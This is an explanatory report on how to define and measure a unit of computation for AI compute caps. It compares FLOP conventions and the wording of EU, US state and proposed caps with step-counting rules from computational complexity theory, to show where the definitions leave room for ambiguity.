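# Defining and measuring a unit of computation for caps on AI

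## What does a compute cap limit, and what do current rules count as an operation?

A compute cap is an upper limit on the computation that a developer may use to train or run an AI system. To train a model, a computer works through a large body of data and gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Running the model, or inference, means applying the trained parameters to a new input, such as a user's question. Both activities consist mostly of arithmetic operations, which can in principle be counted.

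The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of very advanced AI, has drafted an illustrative international agreement that includes such a cap. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the draft limits computation when the worry is capability. Nobody knows what a model can do until after training, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers can estimate computation before training starts, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. Computation also tracks cost closely and capability roughly. MIRI grants that the link to capability is loose, since better data or algorithms can produce a stronger model from less computation, and that there are still technical ambiguities in how to count computation.

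Those ambiguities matter because a number such as 10^26 limits nothing until someone defines what it measures. That requires a unit (what counts as one operation), a scope (whether to count only the final training run or also fine-tuning, failed attempts and the use of other models to generate data for it) and a method of measurement. These choices are separate, so two regulators could agree on the unit and still reach totals for the same model that differ tenfold because one includes more activities.

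*FLOP Counting Model*, from the machine-learning competition platform AIcrowd, describes a small working example of a compute cap. Its Python library, flopscope, limits a program to a fixed budget of operations. The unit is a weighted operation, with an addition counted as 1 per element, an exponential as 16 and rearranging an array as 0. The scope is every counted call that the program makes inside the budget. Flopscope calculates the count for each call from the shapes of the arrays rather than from running time, so the same code gets the same count on a laptop and on a server. It does not run an operation that would exceed the remaining budget. A cap on a large AI model also needs a unit, a scope and a method of measurement, but it has to work across thousands of chips and many kinds of arithmetic, and the developer may not want to cooperate.

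### FLOP, FLOP/s and number formats

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two floating-point numbers. A floating-point number is stored much like scientific notation, as a whole number of limited length times a power of a fixed base. In base 2, the value 6.5 is 13 × 2^-1. The exponent lets a few bits cover both very large and very small values. FP32 uses 32 bits for each number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP4 uses 4. Integer formats have no exponent. INT8, for instance, can represent only 256 values, all of them whole numbers.

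Chips generally run faster in narrower number formats. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives average peak speeds for the hardware behind a sample of machine-learning papers from 2021. The averages are about 6.5 × 10^13 operations per second in FP32 and 3.7 × 10^14 in FP16, which is between five and six times as many. Because a chip's peak speed depends on the format, a counting rule has to specify whether an operation in a narrow format counts the same as one in a wide format. The European Commission treats all precisions equally.

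FLOP is a quantity, like litres, and FLOP/s is a rate, like litres per minute. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many people write the rate as "FLOPS". A quantity suits a limit on training, since a training run has an end, while a rate makes more sense for a model in continuous use. A single bill can use both. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10^26 operations and separately defined a "computing cluster" as one with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real workloads fall well short of the theoretical maximum, and the share they achieve is called utilisation. At the 30 per cent utilisation that Epoch AI suggests as a default for large language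 models, the same cluster would take about 39 days.

Some authors give training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 FLOP/s, which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. People often round this to 10^20.

### Where "six operations per parameter per token" comes from

Most of the arithmetic in a modern language model is matrix multiplication. In a layer with N inputs and M outputs, each output is a weighted sum of all N inputs, so the layer has N × M weights. Computing the outputs takes N × M multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 2 × N × M operations, or two per weight. The chip does this by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum, a step called a multiply-accumulate.

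A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The forward pass, the calculation from input to output, uses nearly every parameter once per token, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token.

Training then adds a backward pass. The computer compares the model's output with the correct one and works back through the layers to find how each weight should change. Every layer needs two results from this. One is the effect of each weight on the error, which takes N × M multiplications per token and N × M additions to sum the results over many tokens. The other is the error to hand back to the layer before, and this is again a product of a vector with an N × M table. Each costs about as much as the forward pass, so the backward pass comes to 4 operations per parameter. The total is 6, and the usual estimate follows:

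training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the threshold in European law.

Epoch AI calls its version of the formula a heuristic, and it has exceptions. A word embedding, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, can hold many parameters but needs only a lookup, with no arithmetic. Attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another, includes computation that grows with the length of the text and involves no parameters. Convolutional networks, common in image processing, use the same parameter many times. The first layer needs less computation during training because it has no earlier layer to pass an error back to. The formula also ignores the weight update after each batch, which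 is reasonable when a batch contains many thousands of tokens.

If a model's architecture is public, one can count its operations layer by layer instead. Epoch AI does this for the 2017 Transformer, the ancestor of today's language models, and gets about 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP per token for the forward pass. Including the backward pass triples that figure, so training for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each takes roughly 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Current legal thresholds are more than a million times higher.

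### Even one FLOP is a convention

All the figures above count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. But many chips carry it out as a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, and some tools, such as flopscope, count it as one operation. Flopscope therefore counts m·k·n operations for multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, while the textbook count is 2·m·k·n. Epoch AI reports that some profilers (programs that record what other programs do) also count one, while chip makers usually count two when they advertise peak speed. Epoch AI itself counts two.

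For the imaginary run, this changes the total from 1.2 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^24, although the chips did the same work. The mismatch can also go unnoticed in an audit. An inspector who estimates a run's total from the chips' advertised speed and the hours they ran will be counting each multiply-add as two operations. If the developer's profiler counts it as one, the two totals will differ by a factor of two even if nobody has made a mistake.

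More complicated functions have no natural operation count. Folding@home's *FLOPS*, a documentation page from a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, counts an exponential, a logarithm and a square root as 1 FLOP each on a graphics processor (GPU). On an ordinary x86 processor, they count as 20, 20 and 15. The project converts all its counts to x86 terms, whatever machine did the work. Flopscope counts an exponential as 16, which is between the two Folding@home figures, or as 1 if the user switches the weights off.

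For AI, the number of operations an exponential counts as matters much less than the number a multiply-accumulate counts as, because matrix multiplication makes up most of the total. Even in Folding@home's code, where exponentials and similar functions make up perhaps a tenth of the instructions, the two counts differ by only about a factor of two.

Someone choosing where to put a cap can reasonably ignore a factor of two. The proposed limits range over a factor of a thousand, as the next pages show, and nobody claims to know the dangerous level to within a factor of two. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and at that rate a factor of two equals less than eight months of progress. The factor matters once the cap exists, because a developer with a strong reason to train the largest permitted model will plan a run close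 to the limit and pick whichever convention gives the lower count.

### What the laws and proposals count

Of the texts below, only the European Union's AI Act has its own definition of the unit. Its *Article 3*, point 67, defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and describes these numbers as a subset of the real numbers that computers typically represent by an integer of fixed precision and an exponent. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

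The word "assignment" is odd because in programming an assignment stores a value under a name, and the usual estimates of training compute don't count that step. Read literally, the definition might count a multiply-accumulate as three operations: the multiplication, the addition and the storing of the new running sum. The imaginary run would then total 1.8 × 10^25 operations. With the two earlier counts, the same run has three possible totals, the lowest of which is below the European threshold. The wording does not exclude the three-operation count, though the drafters probably did not intend it, and the estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token is much closer to what practitioners mean.

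Later work on the Act has not settled the matter. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated in October 2026, describes the amendments that Parliament and Council adopted in May 2026, which left point 67 unchanged. It adds that the Commission had not yet requested technical standards for general-purpose models, which would be an obvious place to define a count. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) summarises the Commission's guidelines, which add a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, above which a model that can generate language, images or video counts as general-purpose. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they guide the Commission's enforcement, which began in August 2026.

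The EU threshold has drawn more complaints about its level than about its unit. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass 10^25 and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the figure.

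American texts count integer as well as floating-point operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting duties for models above 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, with its full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the same threshold and wording for foundation models and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total. The law does not define an operation any further.

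New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act of December 2025 set thresholds of 10^26 "computational operations" and more than $100 million in cost, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). "Computational operations" is a very broad unit, since comparing two numbers or copying one is also a computational operation. In March 2026 the governor signed amendments that removed the cost test. The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, counts integer or floating-point operations, in the same words as California's law.

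None of these laws caps compute, so developers remain free to train bigger models. A developer who crosses 10^25 FLOP in Europe has to notify the authorities and to assess and reduce systemic risks. In California and New York the developer has to publish reports, and the largest companies also need a safety framework. Caps exist only in proposals. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes banning models that exceed 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in running, until an international agreement lifts the ban. Hardware running continuously at 10^20 FLOP/s would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days. Aguirre's definitions measure compute "in FLOP or other units", which leaves the choice of unit open. MIRI's much stricter draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22. MIRI estimates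 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the 10^24 limit.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Limit | Unit as worded | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10^25 | Floating-point operations, with a definition | Presumption of systemic risk, extra duties |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | Reporting to the government |
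| California SB 53 | In force | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | Publication and reporting duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | In force from January 2027 | 10^26 | Integer or floating-point operations | Publication and reporting duties |
| Aguirre's proposal | Proposal | 10^27 for training, 10^20 per second for running | FLOP "or other units" | Prohibition |
| MIRI draft agreement | Proposal | 10^24 for training, 10^23 for post-training | FLOP | Prohibition |

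More depends on how the unit is defined under a cap than under a threshold. If a company misjudges its position under California's law, it publishes a report that wasn't required, or publishes one late. Under a cap, the same mistake can make a run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars illegal. The developer also needs to know in advance whether a run will be legal, because it has to stop before it reaches the limit. California's law partly addresses this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A fuller definition of an operation would help with all three.

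In 2026 the debate turned to slowing AI development as a whole. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of the AI company Anthropic wants third-party evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that competitors can coordinate on safety. Companies can adopt both measures without counting operations, but a pacing agreement that limited the size of training runs would have to define a unit of computation.

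### A run done mostly in integers

A hypothetical training run illustrates the difference between the European and American wording. Suppose a developer finds a way to do nearly all of the run's matrix multiplication in INT8, using floating-point arithmetic only where the range of values requires it, for instance in exponentials, scaling factors and weight updates. The run takes 1.5 × 10^26 operations, counting a multiply-accumulate as two. Of these, 95 per cent are integer operations and 5 per cent, or 7.5 × 10^24, are floating-point.

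California counts operations regardless of the kind of number they use, so the total is 1.5 × 10^26, which is 50% above the threshold, and the model is a frontier model. However, the statute does not say how many operations a multiply-accumulate counts as. A developer who counts it as one gets a total of little more than 7.5 × 10^25, which would put the model below the threshold.

The natural reading of the European definition counts only the run's floating-point operations. That count is 7.5 × 10^24, below the 10^25 threshold, although the run's full total is fifteen times that figure. The model would therefore exceed the higher American threshold but not the lower European one.

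The word "assignment" could reverse this. If every floating-point operation also stores its result, and the storing counts, the score doubles to 1.5 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. An even more literal reading would treat every integer operation in the run as involving floating-point numbers, which brings the score to the full 1.5 × 10^26. Article 3 describes floating-point numbers as a subset of the real numbers, and the number 5 belongs to that subset whether a chip stores it as INT8 or as FP16. A court would probably reject this reading because the term "floating-point" would then exclude almost nothing, but a developer could not be sure of that before paying for the run.

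In such cases, the European Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it stays below the 10^25 threshold. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lets the Commission judge the amount of training computation by estimated cost, time or energy as well as by operations. An integer run also takes chips, months and electricity, so it would register on those measures. A cap defined only in FLOP has no such fallback. If MIRI's limit of 10^24 covered only floating-point operations, the run above would still exceed it, at 7.5 × 10^24. But if the developer raised the integer share from 95 to 99.5 per cent, the same total of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would include only 7.5 × 10^23 floating-point operations, which is within the limit.

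## What is one step in a mathematical model of computation?

Computer scientists needed to define an operation long before regulators did, because they couldn't compare two algorithms by their number of steps without deciding what a step is. Alan Cobham raised the question in the mid-1960s, and Cook (1983) concluded in *An Overview of Computational Complexity* that it has "no single clear answer". The field instead has several models of computation, each a mathematical description of a computer with its own kind of step.

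### One step in four models

The simplest mathematical model of computation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in the 1930s. Miltzow (2026), in *Beyond Bits*, compares it to a worker with a short list of rules and an endless strip of paper divided into squares. In one step, the worker reads the symbol in the current square, writes a symbol there, moves one square left or right, and goes to whichever rule comes next.

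Suppose the task is to add 1 to a binary number. The worker starts at the rightmost digit. If the digit is 1, the worker changes it to 0 and moves left. If it is 0, or the space is blank, the worker writes 1 and stops. Turning 0111 (seven) into 1000 (eight) takes four steps, and adding 1 to a number made up of a million 1s takes a million and one steps.

A random access machine, or RAM, is closer to a real computer. *Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) describes a version in which a finite program works on an endless row of registers, each of which can hold an integer of any size. One step is one instruction, such as loading a constant, adding or subtracting two registers, copying a register, or jumping to another line of the program if a register is positive. A program can also use the number in one register as the address of another, which is why the machine is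 called "random access". To add 1 to a number, the program loads the constant 1 into a spare register and then adds the two registers, which takes two steps however long the number is.

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. One step is one gate, which computes one bit from one or two others. Cook measures the difficulty of a function by the size of the smallest circuit that computes it for all inputs of a given length. A circuit that adds 1 to a four-bit number, ignoring overflow, needs six gates: a NOT for the last digit, two ANDs for the carries and three XORs for the other digits (an XOR outputs 1 when its inputs differ). It uses all six for every four-bit input, whereas the Turing machine needs only one step to turn 1000 into 1001. The count depends on which types of gate are allowed. With only AND, OR and NOT, each XOR takes four gates, and the obvious design needs 13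 in total because two of the XORs can reuse the ANDs that compute the carries.

The lambda calculus has only expressions, with no tape or registers. The expression λx.M stands for a function that takes x and returns M. One step, called a beta step, applies such a function to an argument N by substituting N for every x in M. In this notation the number 7 is a function that applies another function f seven times in a row. Adding 1 to any number written this way takes three beta steps. But one of those steps puts f into seven places when the number is 7, and into a million places when it is a million.

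### Three ways to charge for a RAM instruction

Most analyses of algorithms use a random-access machine (RAM). *Which arithmetic operations can be performed in constant time* (Grandjean and Jachiet, 2022) points out that textbooks define this machine differently. Some allow only addition and subtraction, while others also allow multiplication and division, or bitwise logic. They also differ on whether to limit the size of a register.

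There are two classic rules for counting steps. Under the unit-cost rule, every instruction counts as one step. Under the logarithmic-cost rule, an instruction counts as one step for each binary digit in the numbers it handles. Cook and Reckhow prefer the logarithmic rule because registers in their model can hold arbitrarily large integers, while a real machine would need many fixed-length words to store a very large one. A 6,400-bit number, for example, fills a hundred 64-bit words.

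Here is the cost of adding 1 in each model, for the number seven and for a number that consists of a million binary 1s:

| Model | One step | Seven | A million 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine | Read and write one square, move by one | 4 | 1,000,001 |
| RAM, unit cost | One instruction | 2 | 2 |
| RAM, logarithmic cost | One binary digit of an operand | 5 | 1,000,002 |
| Boolean circuit | One gate | 6 | 2,000,000 |
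| Lambda calculus | One substitution | 3 | 3 |

The word RAM is a compromise between the two rules. It still counts each operation as one step, but limits each register to a word of w bits, where w is just large enough to hold any memory address. Reading a word, writing a word, adding two words and comparing two words each count as one step. *Compressing Dynamic Fully Indexable Dictionaries in Word-RAM* (2026) sets out the standard version, in which multiplying two words also counts as one step. Counting multiplication and addition equally is a convention. By the school method, multiplying two 64-bit words takes 4,096 one-bit products, while adding them takes about 64 one-bit additions.

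Grandjean and Jachiet study a RAM whose registers can only hold values up to a fixed multiple of the input size and whose only arithmetic instruction is addition. They show that after a preparation phase proportional to the length of the input, this machine can also subtract, multiply, divide and take square roots, each in a constant number of steps. Adding a multiplication instruction therefore saves at most a constant factor after the preparation, although it can save more than that on a machine with unlimited registers.

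### Eighty-seven squarings

Suppose a unit-cost RAM can multiply, and a program starts with 2 and squares repeatedly, producing 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. After k squarings the register holds 2^(2^k), which has 2^k + 1 bits. Ten squarings give a number with 309 decimal digits, and 87 squarings give one with about 1.5 × 10^26 bits.

A developer who counted each arithmetic operation as one step, however large the numbers, would report 87 operations, but writing down the result one bit at a time would take more operations than California's threshold of 10^26. Cook makes the same point with a hundred squarings, whose result would not fit on all the world's storage media.

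The logarithmic rule removes most of the problem. Cook and Reckhow left multiplication out of their machine, but if a multiplication counted as many steps as the combined length of its two operands, as an addition does, the 87 squarings would count as about 3.1 × 10^26 steps. That total is still too low, because the work of long multiplication grows with the product of the two lengths, not their sum. *How Fast Can We Multiply Large Integers on an Actual Computer?* (2014) suggests a finer rule. For numbers of up to k words, it counts a multiplication as k² steps and any other operation as k.

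Repeated addition makes numbers grow far more slowly than repeated squaring. Adding a number to itself makes it only one bit longer, so T additions produce numbers of roughly T bits. The squaring trick fails quickly on ordinary AI hardware because the number formats have a fixed width. The largest finite number in FP16 is 65,504, and squaring 2 four times gives 65,536.

### What oversized steps can buy

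Unit cost, which counts each instruction as one step, becomes absurd when numbers can be huge, because a program can pack many small numbers into one huge number and calculate with all of them in a single instruction. The best-known example is the factoring method in Shamir's *Factoring Numbers in O(log n) Arithmetic Steps* (1977, published in a journal in 1979).

A small decimal example shows how the method works. Two squarings turn 11 into 11^4 = 14,641, and the digits 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 are the numbers of ways to choose 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 things out of four. A few divisions and subtractions isolate the middle digit, 6, which gives the factorial of 4, because 4! = 6 × 2! × 2! = 24. For larger numbers, these counts don't fit in single digits, so Shamir spaces them out by using powers of 2^n + 1 instead of powers of 11. Each factorial is computed from the factorial of half the number, so even the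 factorial of a very large number takes few steps.

A program that can compute factorials can also use them to find factors. The numbers n and i! share a factor greater than 1 exactly when n has a factor between 2 and i. The program can therefore find the smallest factor of n greater than 1 by binary search, halving the range of possible values of i each time. Shamir uses a variant of this search that reuses intermediate results, and finds a factor of n in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits in n.

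But the largest number in the calculation has about n² bits, which is about 10^1233 bits for a 2,048-bit n, a common size in encryption. Shamir said explicitly that the result gives no fast method on a Turing machine. It also did not harm RSA, an encryption system he had co-invented, which depends on factoring being hard. *The Tale of One-way Functions* says that cryptographers responded by dismissing the unit-cost model.

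If a power such as 2^m also counts as one operation, factoring can take fewer operations than Shamir's count. Prunescu and Shunia (2025), in *Elementary closed-forms for non-trivial divisors*, give a formula that finds a factor of any composite number. The formula uses the same number of operations however long the number is, but evaluating it takes exponential time.

Factoring is only one case. Hartmanis and Simon showed in 1974 that a unit-cost RAM with multiplication and bitwise logic can solve, in a polynomial number of steps, exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. This works because one very long register can hold every configuration the Turing machine might reach, and a few instructions can then process them all together. Schönhage (1979), in *On the Power of Random Access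 Machines*, showed that integer division can replace bitwise logic. *Recursion schemes, discrete differential equations and characterization of polynomial time computation* (2018) states that a unit-cost RAM with only addition and subtraction can compute in polynomial time what a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time, and that adding multiplication and division lets it compute everything a Turing machine can compute in polynomial space.

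Other instruction sets give stranger results. *The RAM equivalent of P vs. RP* (2013) describes a unit-cost RAM with arithmetic, bitwise logic and bit shifts. It can solve in a constant number of steps any problem that takes a Turing machine "elementary" time, meaning time bounded by a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^...)), of some fixed height. *Computing with and without arbitrary large numbers* (Brand, 2013) gives a similar machine one extra input, which can be any sufficiently large number. The machine can then determine in a constant number of steps whether a given program ever halts, which no Turing machine can do in general. The extra number helps because it can exceed the program's running time. Brand finds that it adds no power if the machine cannot divide.

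### Gurevich's condition

These results suggest that a step should include only a bounded amount of work. In *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, the logician Yuri Gurevich tried to define this precisely. He considers a procedure that, in a single step, marks every neighbour of every marked point in a network. This is clearly parallel work, because the number of changes per step has no limit. But limiting the changes is not enough. Another procedure checks in one step whether any point in the network is isolated and records the answer in a single bit, which changes almost nothing but requires inspecting the whole network.

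Gurevich therefore limits what a step may inspect. Each sequential algorithm must have a fixed, finite list of expressions, such as "the content of the current square", whose values determine what the algorithm does next. If every expression on the list has the same value in two states of the computation, the next step must make the same changes in both. This also puts a fixed limit on the number of changes per step. *Basic interactive algorithms* (Gurevich, 2025) credits Andrei Kolmogorov with an earlier version of the idea, in which an algorithm proceeds in steps whose complexity has a limit set in advance.

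*Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) extends the condition to algorithms that query an outside source, and also limits how much they may exchange with it in one step. The work needed to produce the source's answer is still not counted.

Gurevich's condition is not enough for a compute cap, because it applies at whatever level of detail one chooses to describe the algorithm. Gurevich notes that an algorithm may treat a matrix multiplication or a Fourier transform as a single given operation and leave its execution to the implementation. Repeated squaring also satisfies the condition, because each step reads one register and changes one register, and the condition does not limit the length of the number in the register. A compute cap therefore has to limit both the number of items each step involves and their size.

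Even with both bounds, there is some room to argue about what counts as one step. Schönhage also designed a machine that can only copy, add or subtract 1, or store or retrieve an item in one step. Cook thought it was the most general machine that could still count as doing bounded work per step. Yet it multiplies two n-digit numbers in time proportional to n, and Cook wondered whether counting its operations as single steps was cheating.

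### Which substitutions to count

The lambda calculus seems to have the same defect as unit-cost squaring. The function λx.xx turns an argument a into aa, and a chain of these functions doubles the result at every step. In *(Leftmost-Outermost) Beta Reduction Is Invariant, Indeed*, Accattoli and Dal Lago (2016) construct an expression whose length is proportional to n. After n substitutions, it becomes a tree with 2^n copies of one variable, so 87 substitutions produce about 1.5 × 10^26 copies.

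One remedy resembles logarithmic cost. In *An Invariant Cost Model for the Lambda Calculus*, Dal Lago and Martini count each substitution as the number of symbols it adds to the expression, with a minimum of 1. They prove that the resulting totals agree with Turing machine time up to a polynomial factor. Their proof covers the version of the calculus that evaluates an argument fully before substituting it, as many programming languages do.

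Another idea was to count the steps of a strategy that Jean-Jacques Lévy described in 1978, which keeps their number to a minimum. When an expression contains many copies of the same unfinished calculation, the strategy carries it out in all of them in a single parallel step. But the number of these steps is a very poor measure of the work inside them. Accattoli and Dal Lago cite a family of expressions that Lévy's strategy finishes in a polynomial number of parallel steps, although evaluating them takes more than elementary time. No implementation can therefore carry out each of those steps with a modest amount of work.

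Accattoli and Dal Lago proved that a simpler count works for the whole lambda calculus. They used the leftmost-outermost strategy, which performs one substitution at a time, always choosing the available one that begins furthest to the left. If each substitution counts as one step, the total agrees with the running time of a RAM up to a polynomial factor. This is surprising because the expression that doubles at every step does so under this same strategy.

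The proof avoids the explosion by not writing out the copies. The evaluator attaches a note that x stands for u instead of substituting u for x everywhere. Later it replaces occurrences of x one at a time, and only when a replacement contributes to a further beta step. The final result stays in this compressed form, which for the doubling example is 87 short notes, each describing a tree as two copies of the previous one.

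The same compression doesn't work for the unit-cost RAM. Copies in the lambda calculus are identical, so one description can stand for all of them, but the blocks inside Shamir's numbers hold different values, and arithmetic mixes them. If there were a general way to compress such numbers and still calculate with them efficiently, every problem in PSPACE could be solved in polynomial time.

The leftmost-outermost count would still be a poor unit for a cap, because a single substitution does not correspond to a fixed amount of work. Accattoli and Dal Lago's guarantee covers only the total for a whole computation, and only up to a polynomial factor.

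### Bounding the unit of a cap

The legal definitions are open to the same objections as unit cost. On a literal reading of the European definition, multiplying two matrices could count as one "mathematical operation". The usual count is 8,192 operations for two 16 × 16 matrices and 2 × 10^12 for two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices. California's definition counts "integer or floating-point operations" without limiting the length of the numbers, and ordinary software can multiply million-digit integers with a single command.

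A safer unit would be one addition or multiplication of two numbers of at most, say, 32 bits each. Operations on longer numbers and compound instructions would have to be broken down into these units, much as flopscope does for matrix multiplication. The limit also has to be a fixed number of bits. In the word RAM, the word length grows with the size of the input, which is fine for comparing algorithms but leaves the unit of a cap undefined.

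Developers could still pack more than one small number into 32 bits. In decimal, multiplying 2,003 by 4 gives 8,012, which contains both 2 × 4 = 8 and 3 × 4 = 12. In the same way, one 32-bit multiplication can multiply two 8-bit numbers by a third. The developer gets two products from one counted operation, which is a much smaller problem than getting 10^26 bits from 87 operations.

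## Do different machines agree on step counts up to a polynomial factor?

Adding 1 to a number made up of a million 1s takes a Turing machine a million and one steps and a unit-cost RAM only two. Most of that gap comes from not counting the steps the RAM needs to read its input. In Cook and Reckhow's model, the RAM has to read its input one symbol at a time, so it needs at least a million steps before it can add anything, and the two step counts are much closer. For most pairs of general-purpose machines, if one needs T steps, including those spent reading the input, the other needs at most a constant times a fixed power of T.

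### The invariance thesis

In 1984 Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas generalized these results into the invariance thesis, which is that reasonable machines simulate each other with at most polynomial overhead in time and constant-factor overhead in space. One machine simulates another by running a program that reproduces the other's computation, and the overhead is the extra time or memory this takes. Many theorists use a weak form that drops the condition on space. Accattoli and Dal Lago note that this form is also called the extended Church–Turing thesis. The original Church–Turing thesis, from the 1930s, is that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can, however long it takes.

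Each simulation is a theorem about two fully specified machines. The thesis also claims that the class of reasonable machines includes every machine that matters, which nobody can prove without first defining "reasonable". *On Generic Computational Models* (Falkovich, 2014) quotes van Emde Boas, who called the thesis an assumption "held to be self evident" and described a standard class of machines that includes all variants of Turing machines and RAMs.

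The thesis risks circularity, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample by calling the machine unreasonable. Theorists did this with the RAM that multiplies at unit cost, though they had an independent reason, since its registers soon hold more bits than the world can store. The evidence for the thesis is its track record. The survey *Machine Models and Linear Time Complexity* (Regan, 1993) states that polynomial time means the same thing for just about every sequential model anyone has proposed.

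Gate counts for Boolean circuits agree with Turing machine step counts up to a polynomial factor only if a polynomial-time program has to produce the circuits. A circuit handles inputs of one fixed length, so a problem with inputs of every length needs an infinite family of circuits, and the gate count does not include the work of designing them. Without the condition, such families can even answer questions that no Turing machine can, as Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) point out in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*. Suppose the input is a row of n 1s and the question is whether the nth computer program ever halts. For each length the answer is a fixed yes or no, so a tiny circuit that always outputs that answer is correct, although no general method can find which answer to build in. Counting the operations needed to run a trained AI model, but not those needed to train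 it, similarly leaves out work.

### What the simulations cost

A one-tape Turing machine can simulate one with several tapes, each with its own head, by storing the contents of all the tapes in parallel tracks and marking where each head is. To simulate one step, it sweeps across the used part of its tape to read the symbols under the marks, then sweeps back to make the changes. No head can move more than T squares in T steps, so each sweep takes at most a number of steps proportional to T, and simulating all T steps takes at most on the order of T² steps.

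A second tape greatly reduces the number of steps needed. Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns showed in 1966 that a two-tape machine can simulate T steps of a machine with any fixed number of tapes in about T log T steps. Their machine keeps the simulated heads in one place and moves the data past them. It divides each track into blocks that double in length with distance from the head, and leaves some free room in each block. Most moves change only the small blocks near the head. A block of length 2^i needs rearranging only about once every 2^i steps, and the second tape lets the machine copy it in time proportional to its length. Each block size therefore adds a constant number of steps per simulated step on average, and there are about log T sizes, which gives the total of about T log T.

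A RAM is harder to simulate because a Turing machine can't jump to an address. Cook and Reckhow's simulation keeps a list on one tape of the address and contents of every register the RAM has written to, and scans the list a few times for each instruction. Under logarithmic cost, writing a longer number takes proportionally more steps, so a run of T steps can't make the list much longer than T tape squares. The run has at most T instructions, so the simulation takes about T² steps. Under unit cost, with addition but no multiplication, up to T registers can each hold about T bits, so the list can fill about T² tape squares and the simulation can take about T³ steps.

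| Machine that takes T steps | Machine that imitates it | Steps needed, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Turing machine, many tapes | Turing machine, one tape | T² |
| Turing machine, many tapes | Turing machine, two tapes | T log T |
| RAM, logarithmic cost | Turing machine, many tapes | T² |
| RAM, unit cost, no multiplication | Turing machine, many tapes | T³ |
| Turing machine, many tapes | RAM, logarithmic cost | T log T |

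A machine with many tapes can simulate a logarithmic-cost RAM, and a machine with one tape can simulate the one with many. Chaining these simulations turns T steps on the RAM into at most about T⁴ steps on one tape, which is still polynomial. Theorists can therefore talk about P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, without specifying a machine.

Much of the slowdown when a Turing machine imitates a RAM comes from the geometry of its tapes. Regan reports that a Turing machine whose tapes are d-dimensional grids can imitate a logarithmic-cost RAM running in time T in slightly less than T^(1+1/d) steps. The exponent is 2 for an ordinary tape, 1.5 for a flat grid and about 1.33 for a three-dimensional one. It falls because a head can reach more squares in a given number of moves when it can move in more directions. A RAM can reach exponentially many registers, since each extra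 binary digit in an address doubles the number it can name. Regan cites an argument by Feldman and Shapiro that in a realistic model the number of locations within reach after t steps should grow only polynomially, perhaps as t³.

### Palindromes on one tape

Some of these overheads may only reflect the limits of known methods, but the quadratic slowdown on one tape is unavoidable. The standard example is recognising a palindrome, a string that reads the same in both directions (such as 0110). A two-tape machine copies the input to its second tape, returns one head to the start and compares the two copies in opposite directions. This takes about three steps per symbol, or 3 million steps for a million symbols. The obvious one-tape machine erases the first symbol, moves to the far end, checks that the last symbol matches and erases it, then moves back and repeats. This takes about 5 × 10^11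 steps for a million symbols.

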